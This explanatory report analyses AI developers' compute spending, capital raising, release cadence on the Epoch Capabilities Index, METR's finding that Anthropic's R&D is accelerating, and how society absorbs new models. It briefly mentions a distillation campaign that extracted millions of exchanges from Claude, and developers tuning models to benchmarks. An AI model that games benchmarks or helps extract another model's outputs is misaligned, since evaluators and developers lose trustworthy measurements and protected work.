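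These cases suggest that larger final training runs sometimes brought a poor return. But final runs are a small part of the compute developers buy. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, machine-generated training text, basic research and similar work. The $5 billion total is an estimate. According to Epoch AI, press reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion.

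Much of this experimental work is a search for ways to use less compute, but the search itself needs a large amount. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that the companies use a lot of compute to find out which training recipes work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that a developer must run these experiments before committing to a long, expensive run.

The discovery is also worth more to a company that trains large models. A method that cuts the compute for a final run by 20% saves $100 million on a $500 million run but only $1 million on a $5 million run, and finding it may cost the same in both cases. Once the research succeeds, a large run also becomes a better purchase. Together, these effects are probably the most direct reason the same companies pursue both aims.

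### Where savings on inference go

More efficient inference could also free chips for research. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it halved the compute used for each reply and its users sent the same number of messages, about a quarter of its chips would become free. Moving them to research would increase research compute by about 50% without any new chips.

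However, growing use more than outweighed whatever OpenAI saved on each reply. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on compute for inference, about a quarter of its total compute spending by Epoch AI's estimate. By 2025, inference's share had risen to about half. Research compute still nearly doubled, Epoch AI estimates, because total compute spending grew so much.

Better chips have had a similar effect. OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, about a 9.5-fold rise in two years. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity itself grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. Each unit of power therefore did almost twice as much computing, but OpenAI used the improvement to compute more, and its power use still rose.

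### What customers reward, and how that affects releases

According to Epoch AI, models that run on a personal computer are so close behind frontier models that a company would struggle to keep its market if its models stopped improving. It has to keep improving them or excel at something else, such as integrating them with customers' other software.

Competition shaped GPT-5. Many people had expected a model with that name as early as November 2023, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at it. With Anthropic ahead at coding, OpenAI chose not to spend another year on a larger model. Customers choose the best model they can get now, so competition can favour a smaller model when post-training offers a quicker improvement.

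Anthropic's sales give some idea of how much customers care about quality. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus (S-1) that revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times what it was a year earlier. The number of businesses spending over $100,000 a year with Anthropic had risen from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, to $11.6 billion, but grew by only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion.

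Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to customers who disliked several Claude Opus models and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. If so, a temporary drop in model quality was enough to slow one of the fastest-growing businesses on record. But the evidence is weak. Astra came out on 3 September, so it can explain only the last four weeks of the quarter, and Mowshowitz also mentions Fable's data retention rules and a possible seasonal dip as causes.

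Many customers are content with less than the best model. The Ramp data in the previous section showed frontier models losing share of use among American businesses in the late summer of 2026. But share of revenue matters more to developers. If 45% of tokens go through frontier models, and each costs five times as much as a token from a cheaper model, then frontier models bring in about 80% of the revenue. If a company made its cheaper model by distilling its larger one, sales of the cheaper model also help pay for both.

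The objection is stronger for tasks where performance has a ceiling. If a small model already catches nearly all the harmful messages in a content filter, customers have little reason to pay for a larger one. Pilz and colleagues contrast this with zero-sum competition, such as securities trading or litigation, where a slight advantage over an opponent can decide who wins. Customers in those fields will pay for the leading model even if it is only a little better. As models improve, they should reach the ceiling on more everyday tasks, and developers will depend more on customers with hard or competitive ones.

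### Whether rivals would build it anyway

Several companies have enough compute to build a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million H100 equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. At the end of 2025, three developers probably had more than 1 million H100 equivalents, and a fourth had almost as many.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
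|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

If any one of these five stopped, the others could continue. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't slow frontier model development on its own, and that it considers any further restraint useful only if the whole industry joins in. This reasoning can sustain itself, because each company cites the others as its reason to continue, and its own spending then confirms their belief that it will continue too.

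Smaller rivals differ because they partly depend on the leaders. A follower can learn from publications and rumours which methods work, study a leading model's behaviour, or train on its outputs. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. If a follower's progress depends on copying, a leader that held back would slow the follower too, so the follower would not build the next model in its place.

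Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in company accounts. A follower that can skip much of the experimenting by copying others should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. MiniMax spent about 23% on them, compared with 10% for OpenAI, but Z.ai, another Chinese developer, spent only 12%. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, and it drops to about 12% without the company's video models. Three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from. They differ more clearly in scale. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai $216 million, a few per cent of OpenAI's $5 billion.

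Copying weakens the incentive to lead because it shortens the time in which a developer can charge a premium for a new capability. It also makes it riskier for a developer to stop improving its models, since the existing product soon has cheap competitors. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a developer can recover the cost of a model before others match it. So far the largest developers have responded by spending more, which suggests that they expect to recover their costs in time, or that investors are willing to wait.

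### Capital and chips

The supply of chips is still growing fast. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold growth a year. In 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The record capacity of a single site is growing faster than total sales. By Epoch AI's count, it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which helps developers that want to train one very large model in one place.

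The leading developers' spending on compute is rising faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth at about threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Revenue has not always covered these costs, and investors have had to supply the difference. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference against revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. OpenAI's costs that year were about $34 billion, including $19 billion for research and development, against revenue of about $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as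 AI Race Intensified* (2026).

Anthropic raised far more in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public. The sale brought in $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and technology companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought another $26.0 billion of shares, for a total of $119.5 billion. The purpose was to stay ahead in the AI race and invest in computing infrastructure to train models, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). In the S-1, Anthropic wrote that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute".

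The company's share of the money, about $118 billion before fees, would pay for almost three years of compute at the third-quarter rate. If spending keeps growing fourfold a year, the money would last about 14 months. Neither estimate counts Anthropic's revenue, which in the second quarter was a little over two dollars for every dollar spent on compute, up from about 70 cents at the end of 2025.

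Some of this capital comes from Anthropic's own suppliers. Forlini (2026) notes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. When a supplier buys shares, some of the money can return to it as payment for chips or computing capacity. The $26.0 billion is therefore weaker evidence of outside confidence than the sale to the public.

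Anthropic's public share sale took place in a bad month for AI shares. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. Two weeks later Anthropic still priced its shares above the planned range and sold 980 million of them instead of 825 million, not counting the underwriters' extra allotment. Investors had become more doubtful about AI companies in general but would still pay for a stake in a leading developer, though one sale can't show how long that will last.

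A longer fall in share prices would reduce spending only slowly, because developers have already signed contracts. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure agreements in the S-1, and Anthropic must pay 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. From the same document, Forlini puts the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz at about $800 billion. Once a company has to pay for chips anyway, using them to train a larger model costs little extra. If revenue falls short, the same contracts could threaten the company's survival.

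The cloud companies that build the data centres also face limits. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that in the third quarter the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate.

The supply of chips also limits how far developers can scale. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, or somewhat more, at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity had quadrupled in a year, while the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year by Epoch AI's latest figure. At those rates, OpenAI alone would need every AI chip in the world in a little over five years. Epoch AI expects that OpenAI and Anthropic may increase their shares quickly for the next few years, but that continued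 scaling after that would require an economic transformation. The assumption that capital and chips will be available is well supported for the next year or two, but much less so for the 2030s.

### The motives developers state

Developers give reasons beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the scientific case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

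The hope of scientific benefit is a reason to pursue both size and efficiency. A larger model might solve a problem that no existing model can, and more laboratories can use a cheaper one. This hope may well be a sincere motive for building such models, but competition explains more about when they appear. A company interested only in medical progress would have less reason to rush out a model because a competitor was ahead at coding.

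Another motive is to automate AI research. Mowshowitz reads this as Anthropic's core business plan and reports that, in its S-1, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On this view, the developer's own researchers are the most valuable users of its next model, so a large training run could be worth its price even if outside customers preferred a cheaper model. Anthropic wrote the S-1 for investors, so it has reason to present its plans as both ambitious and necessary. Still, developers' spending fits this plan better than it fits current sales alone, particularly at OpenAI, whose costs in 2025 were more than two and a half times its revenue.

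In 2023, Pilz and colleagues raised the possibility that if models become able to improve chips and algorithms, the developers with the most compute could run the most automated researchers and use them to raise their compute efficiency further. A company's stock of chips would then affect how quickly its methods improve, as well as how large a model it can train.

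## What counts as a new generation, and how often one arrives

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, nearly 13 months later. In the first 11 of those months it also released at least 17 other models, about one every 20 days. How often a new generation arrives therefore depends on whether we count only whole version numbers or every release, and neither count measures how much more the models could do.

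### Releases, versions and generations

A release is any model or update that a developer makes available, and its version number is a label the developer chooses. A generation is one or more releases that together raise capability enough to change what users and regulators have to deal with.

Version numbers follow capability only loosely. GPT-5.1 scored 0.4 points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 5.9 points between April and August 2026, but DeepSeek only added a date to the model's name. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released three models numbered 5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.5, Terra matched GPT-5.5, and Luna matched the older GPT-5.4.

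Measured capability can also rise without a new model. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, through the test's standard interface and 99.9% with a different harness. More reasoning can raise scores too. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 57 points on its Intelligence Index at the highest reasoning setting and 43 at the lowest, a difference more than twice the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

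### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single test can track progress from GPT-4 to GPT-6, because models eventually get nearly every question right and the test stops telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines results from many tests, 41 of them according to Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams in which people answer different questions. For each model and benchmark, it assumes:

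Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 155 should score 73%, and one at 165 should score 95%. Another ten points of capability would add only four percentage points, so this benchmark is of little use for comparing models above 165.

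The software uses only the benchmark scores to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all of those scores together. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests, because their scores show which test is harder.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intends ten points to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half of its attempts. If that relation holds, a rise of 14 points a year means the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

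The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount of capability. This objection matters most for claims about acceleration, because stretching one part of the scale can make a steady trend appear to speed up or slow down. It matters less for ranking models or noticing that one release changed very little.

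Most scores come with a 90% interval, which shows how far the score moves when Epoch AI refits the index on 500 random resamplings of the data. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, with an interval of 156.4 to 161.5. The intervals of two models can overlap even when one is clearly better, because an error in estimating a benchmark's difficulty may move both scores in the same direction. The intervals don't account for the possibility that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

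Scores also change between editions of the index, because each new result affects the whole fit. GPT-5.4 was 2.5 points above GPT-5.2 in an August 2026 edition and 3.2 points above it in the September edition, though neither model had changed. Comparisons between releases should therefore use scores from a single edition.

### OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

The September edition uses data from 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra appeared. This table leaves out specialised models, smaller models, and the "Pro" versions, which use more computation per answer.

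| Model | Released | Days since previous row | ECI (90% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | | 150.0 (fixed) | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.6 (148.6 to 150.8) | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.3 (151.7 to 155.1) | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 | 156.5 (154.6 to 158.4) | +3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.7 (156.4 to 161.5) | +2.2 |
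| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4) | +2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | Not in this edition | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | About 70 | Not in this edition | Unknown |

GPT-5.1 came 98 days after GPT-5, the longest wait in the table, and had the worst result, with no measurable gain. An update can also improve speed or tone, which the index doesn't measure. GPT-5.2 followed 28 days later, the shortest wait, with the largest gain. It is the only model whose interval is entirely above its predecessor's. The score rose 11.1 points in the 336 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 12 points a year.

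MindStudio reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the index but gives no score. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score in the September edition, 162.5, so Astra probably scored at least 1.4 points above Sol. Epoch AI's trend for record-setting models reaches 165.3 on Astra's release date, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. A score on the trend line would put Astra 4.2 points above Sol, the largest step in the sequence. It would also put Astra 15.3 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, a smaller gain than the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which took 29 months.

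### How the choice of models changes the count

Most claims about how often models arrive depend on which models someone chose to list. The counts below all come from Epoch AI's September data and cover the 336 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What is being counted | Number after GPT-5 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every OpenAI model with a score | 17 | 20 days |
| Later dates with at least one release | 9 | 37 days |
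| Numbered versions, including GPT-5.3 Codex | 6 | 56 days |
| Numbered versions, without GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 | 67 days |
| Gains of five ECI points | 2.2 | 152 days |

GPT-5.4 looks like a large update if GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, is left out, and a minor one if it is included. Including it splits the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 into a gain of 2.9 points in 56 days and a gain of 0.3 points in 28 days. The count of 17 is also too low, because Epoch AI concentrates on models that may be near the frontier and scores only those with at least four benchmark results. Release dates depend on more than research progress, including safety delays, as with GPT-6 Astra, and government review, as with GPT-5.6.

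Anthropic's Opus line followed a similar pattern. Six new versions followed Claude Opus 4 between May 2025 and July 2026, one every 71 days on average. Opus 4.5 gained 5.5 points and Opus 4.6 gained 5.0, but Opus 4.7 gained only 1.0.

How often a new generation arrives depends on how large an improvement must be to count as one. The next table uses three possible sizes and two rates of progress, which Epoch AI measured for the best models before and after developers began training models to reason at length. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score is for the June 2023 version, the earliest version with a score.

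| Size of step | Comparable to | At 6 points a year | At 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | About one doubling of METR's time horizon | 10 months | 4 months |
| 13.2 points | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 | 26 months | 11 months |
| 23.8 points | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 48 months | 20 months |

If a new generation is a step that feels as large as the one from the first ChatGPT to GPT-4, one should therefore arrive about every 11 months at the recent rate. Schools and regulators may have to respond to smaller steps. If a five-point gain lets a model finish tasks twice as long, a model that students used for occasional help could become able to do a whole assignment.

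### How long a model stays in the lead

On the September data, GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The second-longest lead, according to Epoch AI, belonged to OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, which led for 104 days on the same data.

Between August 2025 and June 2026 the lead changed seven times, or about every 44 days. Five of the seven new leading models came from OpenAI, so a customer could have kept up with most changes without switching suppliers. Some leads were tiny. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8. In the August edition, Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, so by those scores it never took the lead.

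GPT-4's long lead ended by a similarly small margin when Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher. If a new leader had to win by two points, GPT-4 would have led for 14 months, until GPT-4o. The exact length of any lead is therefore uncertain, but the difference between GPT-4's year in the lead and the few weeks typical of 2026 is too large to be a result of the scoring.

### Whether capability is rising faster

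Model releases have become more frequent since GPT-4, and capability has grown faster. Epoch AI's September data include 4 OpenAI models from 2023, 10 from 2024, 17 from 2025 and 11 from 2026 through mid-August, a rate of about 18 a year for 2026. Some of the early growth may reflect better coverage of recent models. Over the same years, the best score's annual rise increased from 6 points to 14.

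That change came in September 2024, with OpenAI's first reasoning models. In an April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, and checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models apparently drove the acceleration.

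The public frontier has since risen at a nearly constant rate. The record rose from 136.6 to 150.0 in the 329 days up to GPT-5's release, and to 162.5 in the 306 days from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which is just under 15 points a year in both periods. No model beat Fable 5 in the following ten weeks or so, to mid-August 2026, and by then the trend line was two points above its score. The public scores up to that point therefore show only one acceleration, in 2024.

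### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public scores leave out models that developers have built but not released. METR included some of these when it studied Anthropic from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have results that someone can check, such as a program that must pass a set of tests.

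A METR team equal to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

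The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, so scores on the two scales are not directly comparable. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also draws on other evidence, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

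When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, part of the doubling comes from a low starting point.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. That explanation is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph by model family and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well. On that reading, the rate of progress did increase after the jump, but it less than doubled.

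Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR's full case may therefore be stronger than the public one, but readers can't check. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

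### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence of AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had helped.

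*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a rival explanation for why Anthropic's progress roughly doubled. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled about a year earlier, in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and nobody credited AI assistants for that. Perhaps Anthropic later got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training.

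Epoch AI's public data fit this account fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and then about 22 points a year up to Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, or 1.4 times if the second period runs to mid-August. A late start on reasoning training can explain when the pace changed, but AI assistance may still be what sustains the faster pace now. The evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations is probably in the material Anthropic removed.

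Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but a developer also needs compute for experiments, and faster researchers give it a reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses this formula for progress in software:

Progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI tripled the effective amount of research labour alone, progress would be 1.8 times as fast. If a company also tripled its research compute, progress would be three times as fast. Tadepalli, who counts the growth in research compute separately, puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The difference from METR's 80% is partly due to how compute growth is classified, since a company that buys more compute because its AI researchers can use it is still responding to AI. The distinction still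 matters to regulators because a law could limit research compute.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The steps are:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress.
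2. Better methods depend on both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
3. Later improvements are harder to find, so the boost to labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. This takes the figure to perhaps ten.

In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, some staff gave estimates as high as 12-fold, close to Cotra's result. METR gave the polls little weight because people answered without much thought. Step 2 also assumes that experiment compute did not grow faster than before, which Tadepalli disputes.

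Direct measurements of AI's share of research work suggest a smaller boost. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If research consisted entirely of such tasks and staff spent no time on the 46% they handed over, they would work about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

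These shares are hard to reconcile with a tenfold boost unless agents also do a lot of work that nobody would have done otherwise, such as running many extra experiments in parallel. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. AI assistance is probably one reason for Anthropic's faster progress, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it is the main one.

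Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". The company must treat it as met if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

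*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the public frontier also doubled its pace, from 14 points a year to 28, a five-point step would take about two months instead of four.

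## What it takes for society to absorb a generation

Since late 2024, the best models have gained five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index about every four months. Society has absorbed a step of that size, or one generation, when three processes are largely complete: people start using the new models, organisations change how they work, and defenders close the weaknesses that the models expose. The defenders include programmers who repair software and moderators who screen scientific papers. The three processes move at very different speeds.

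*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for putting much more effort into defence, for two reasons. Controlling which systems developers build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of capable developers grows, and such controls also get in the way of beneficial uses.

### How fast people take up new models

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. That figure covers all of OpenAI's products, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

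These people already have the product, so a developer can give them a new model by replacing the one behind the text box. It took years to reach a billion people, but an upgrade can reach many of them in a day. The figures show little about what people do with the models, however, because someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who delegates half their job to a model.

### The argument that diffusion sets the pace

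The best-known case for expecting slow social change is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category. They mean that AI will change society in the way those technologies did, through a series of stages that each take time. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the argument, gives an example of each stage:

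1. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as language models.
2. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. In early adoption, individuals start using the products, for example to make simple apps.
4. In adaptation, people reorganise their activities around the technology. Software could become so cheap to write that everyone has programs made just for them.

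A better model speeds up only the first stage directly. Electrification shows why the last stage can take so long. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged their buildings and their workers' jobs to suit.

The argument depends on how quickly organisations change once they have a model, not on AI progress being slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who had come to favour their thesis because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it. By the same logic, an impressive model is not evidence against the thesis.

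Kapoor and Narayanan still held this view in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI could transform society, but expect the pace to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI capabilities. They also think institutions need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers the framework the right one "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Even then, Narayanan expects no laboratory milestone that would suddenly put everyone out of work.

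Critics object to comparing AI with earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past inventions. Gradual and abrupt changes can look alike in their early stages, so evidence from 2026 can test whether organisations are changing slowly now, but not whether they will always do so.

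### What 2026 has shown about firms

Software development is a hard test for the diffusion argument because AI agents have spread furthest there. The change for individual programmers was fast. In February, Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". On that account, programming changed more in two months than in years of gradual improvement.

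It is harder to tell how far whole companies have changed. In April 2026 a critic claimed that Google's engineers had fallen far behind, and Willison collected the replies. One Google manager replied that more than 40,000 of the company's software engineers used coding agents every week. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the critic's claim completely false. The critic then reported hearing privately from Google staff who had expressed fears. Both sides could be partly right, because an engineer can use an agent every week and still do most of the job the old way.

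Output seems to have changed less than the tools have. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI made research engineers at the leading companies about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and that this had since risen to about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic, a further gain of about 14%. It attributes some of that gain to better models, and some to people learning to use them, changing their routines and moving to work where AI helps most. Most other firms have probably gained less, because these two companies have early access, expert staff and strong incentives to change.

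One reason is that methods that suit a small team do not work for a large one. According to an article that the software engineer Martin Fowler quoted, a single keen team can make almost any agent work because its members sit together, review each other's code and know how much freedom to give the software. Two hundred people can't work that way, so someone has to decide how they will share information.

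Outside software, spending is a rough guide to how quickly society absorbs AI. The number of large businesses buying from Anthropic has risen twelvefold since September 2025, which shows that firms can buy AI very quickly, but buying it is an early step in changing how a business works.

The 2026 evidence therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion more strongly for organisations than for individuals, whose habits can change in a season. This difference matters for safety because slow diffusion can delay defence more than attack. A hospital has to retrain staff and replace old systems before it is secure against a new kind of attack, while an attacker may need only one person and a model.

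### The adaptation window

Defenders have some time to prepare, because a new capability usually appears first in a few expensive, closely held models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer, which runs from when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI until attackers can do it. It is also called the adaptation window, which is usually counted from the capability's first appearance in a frontier model until it is cheap and widely available. Toner's buffer can start earlier, because defenders can begin work once they have a clear forecast.

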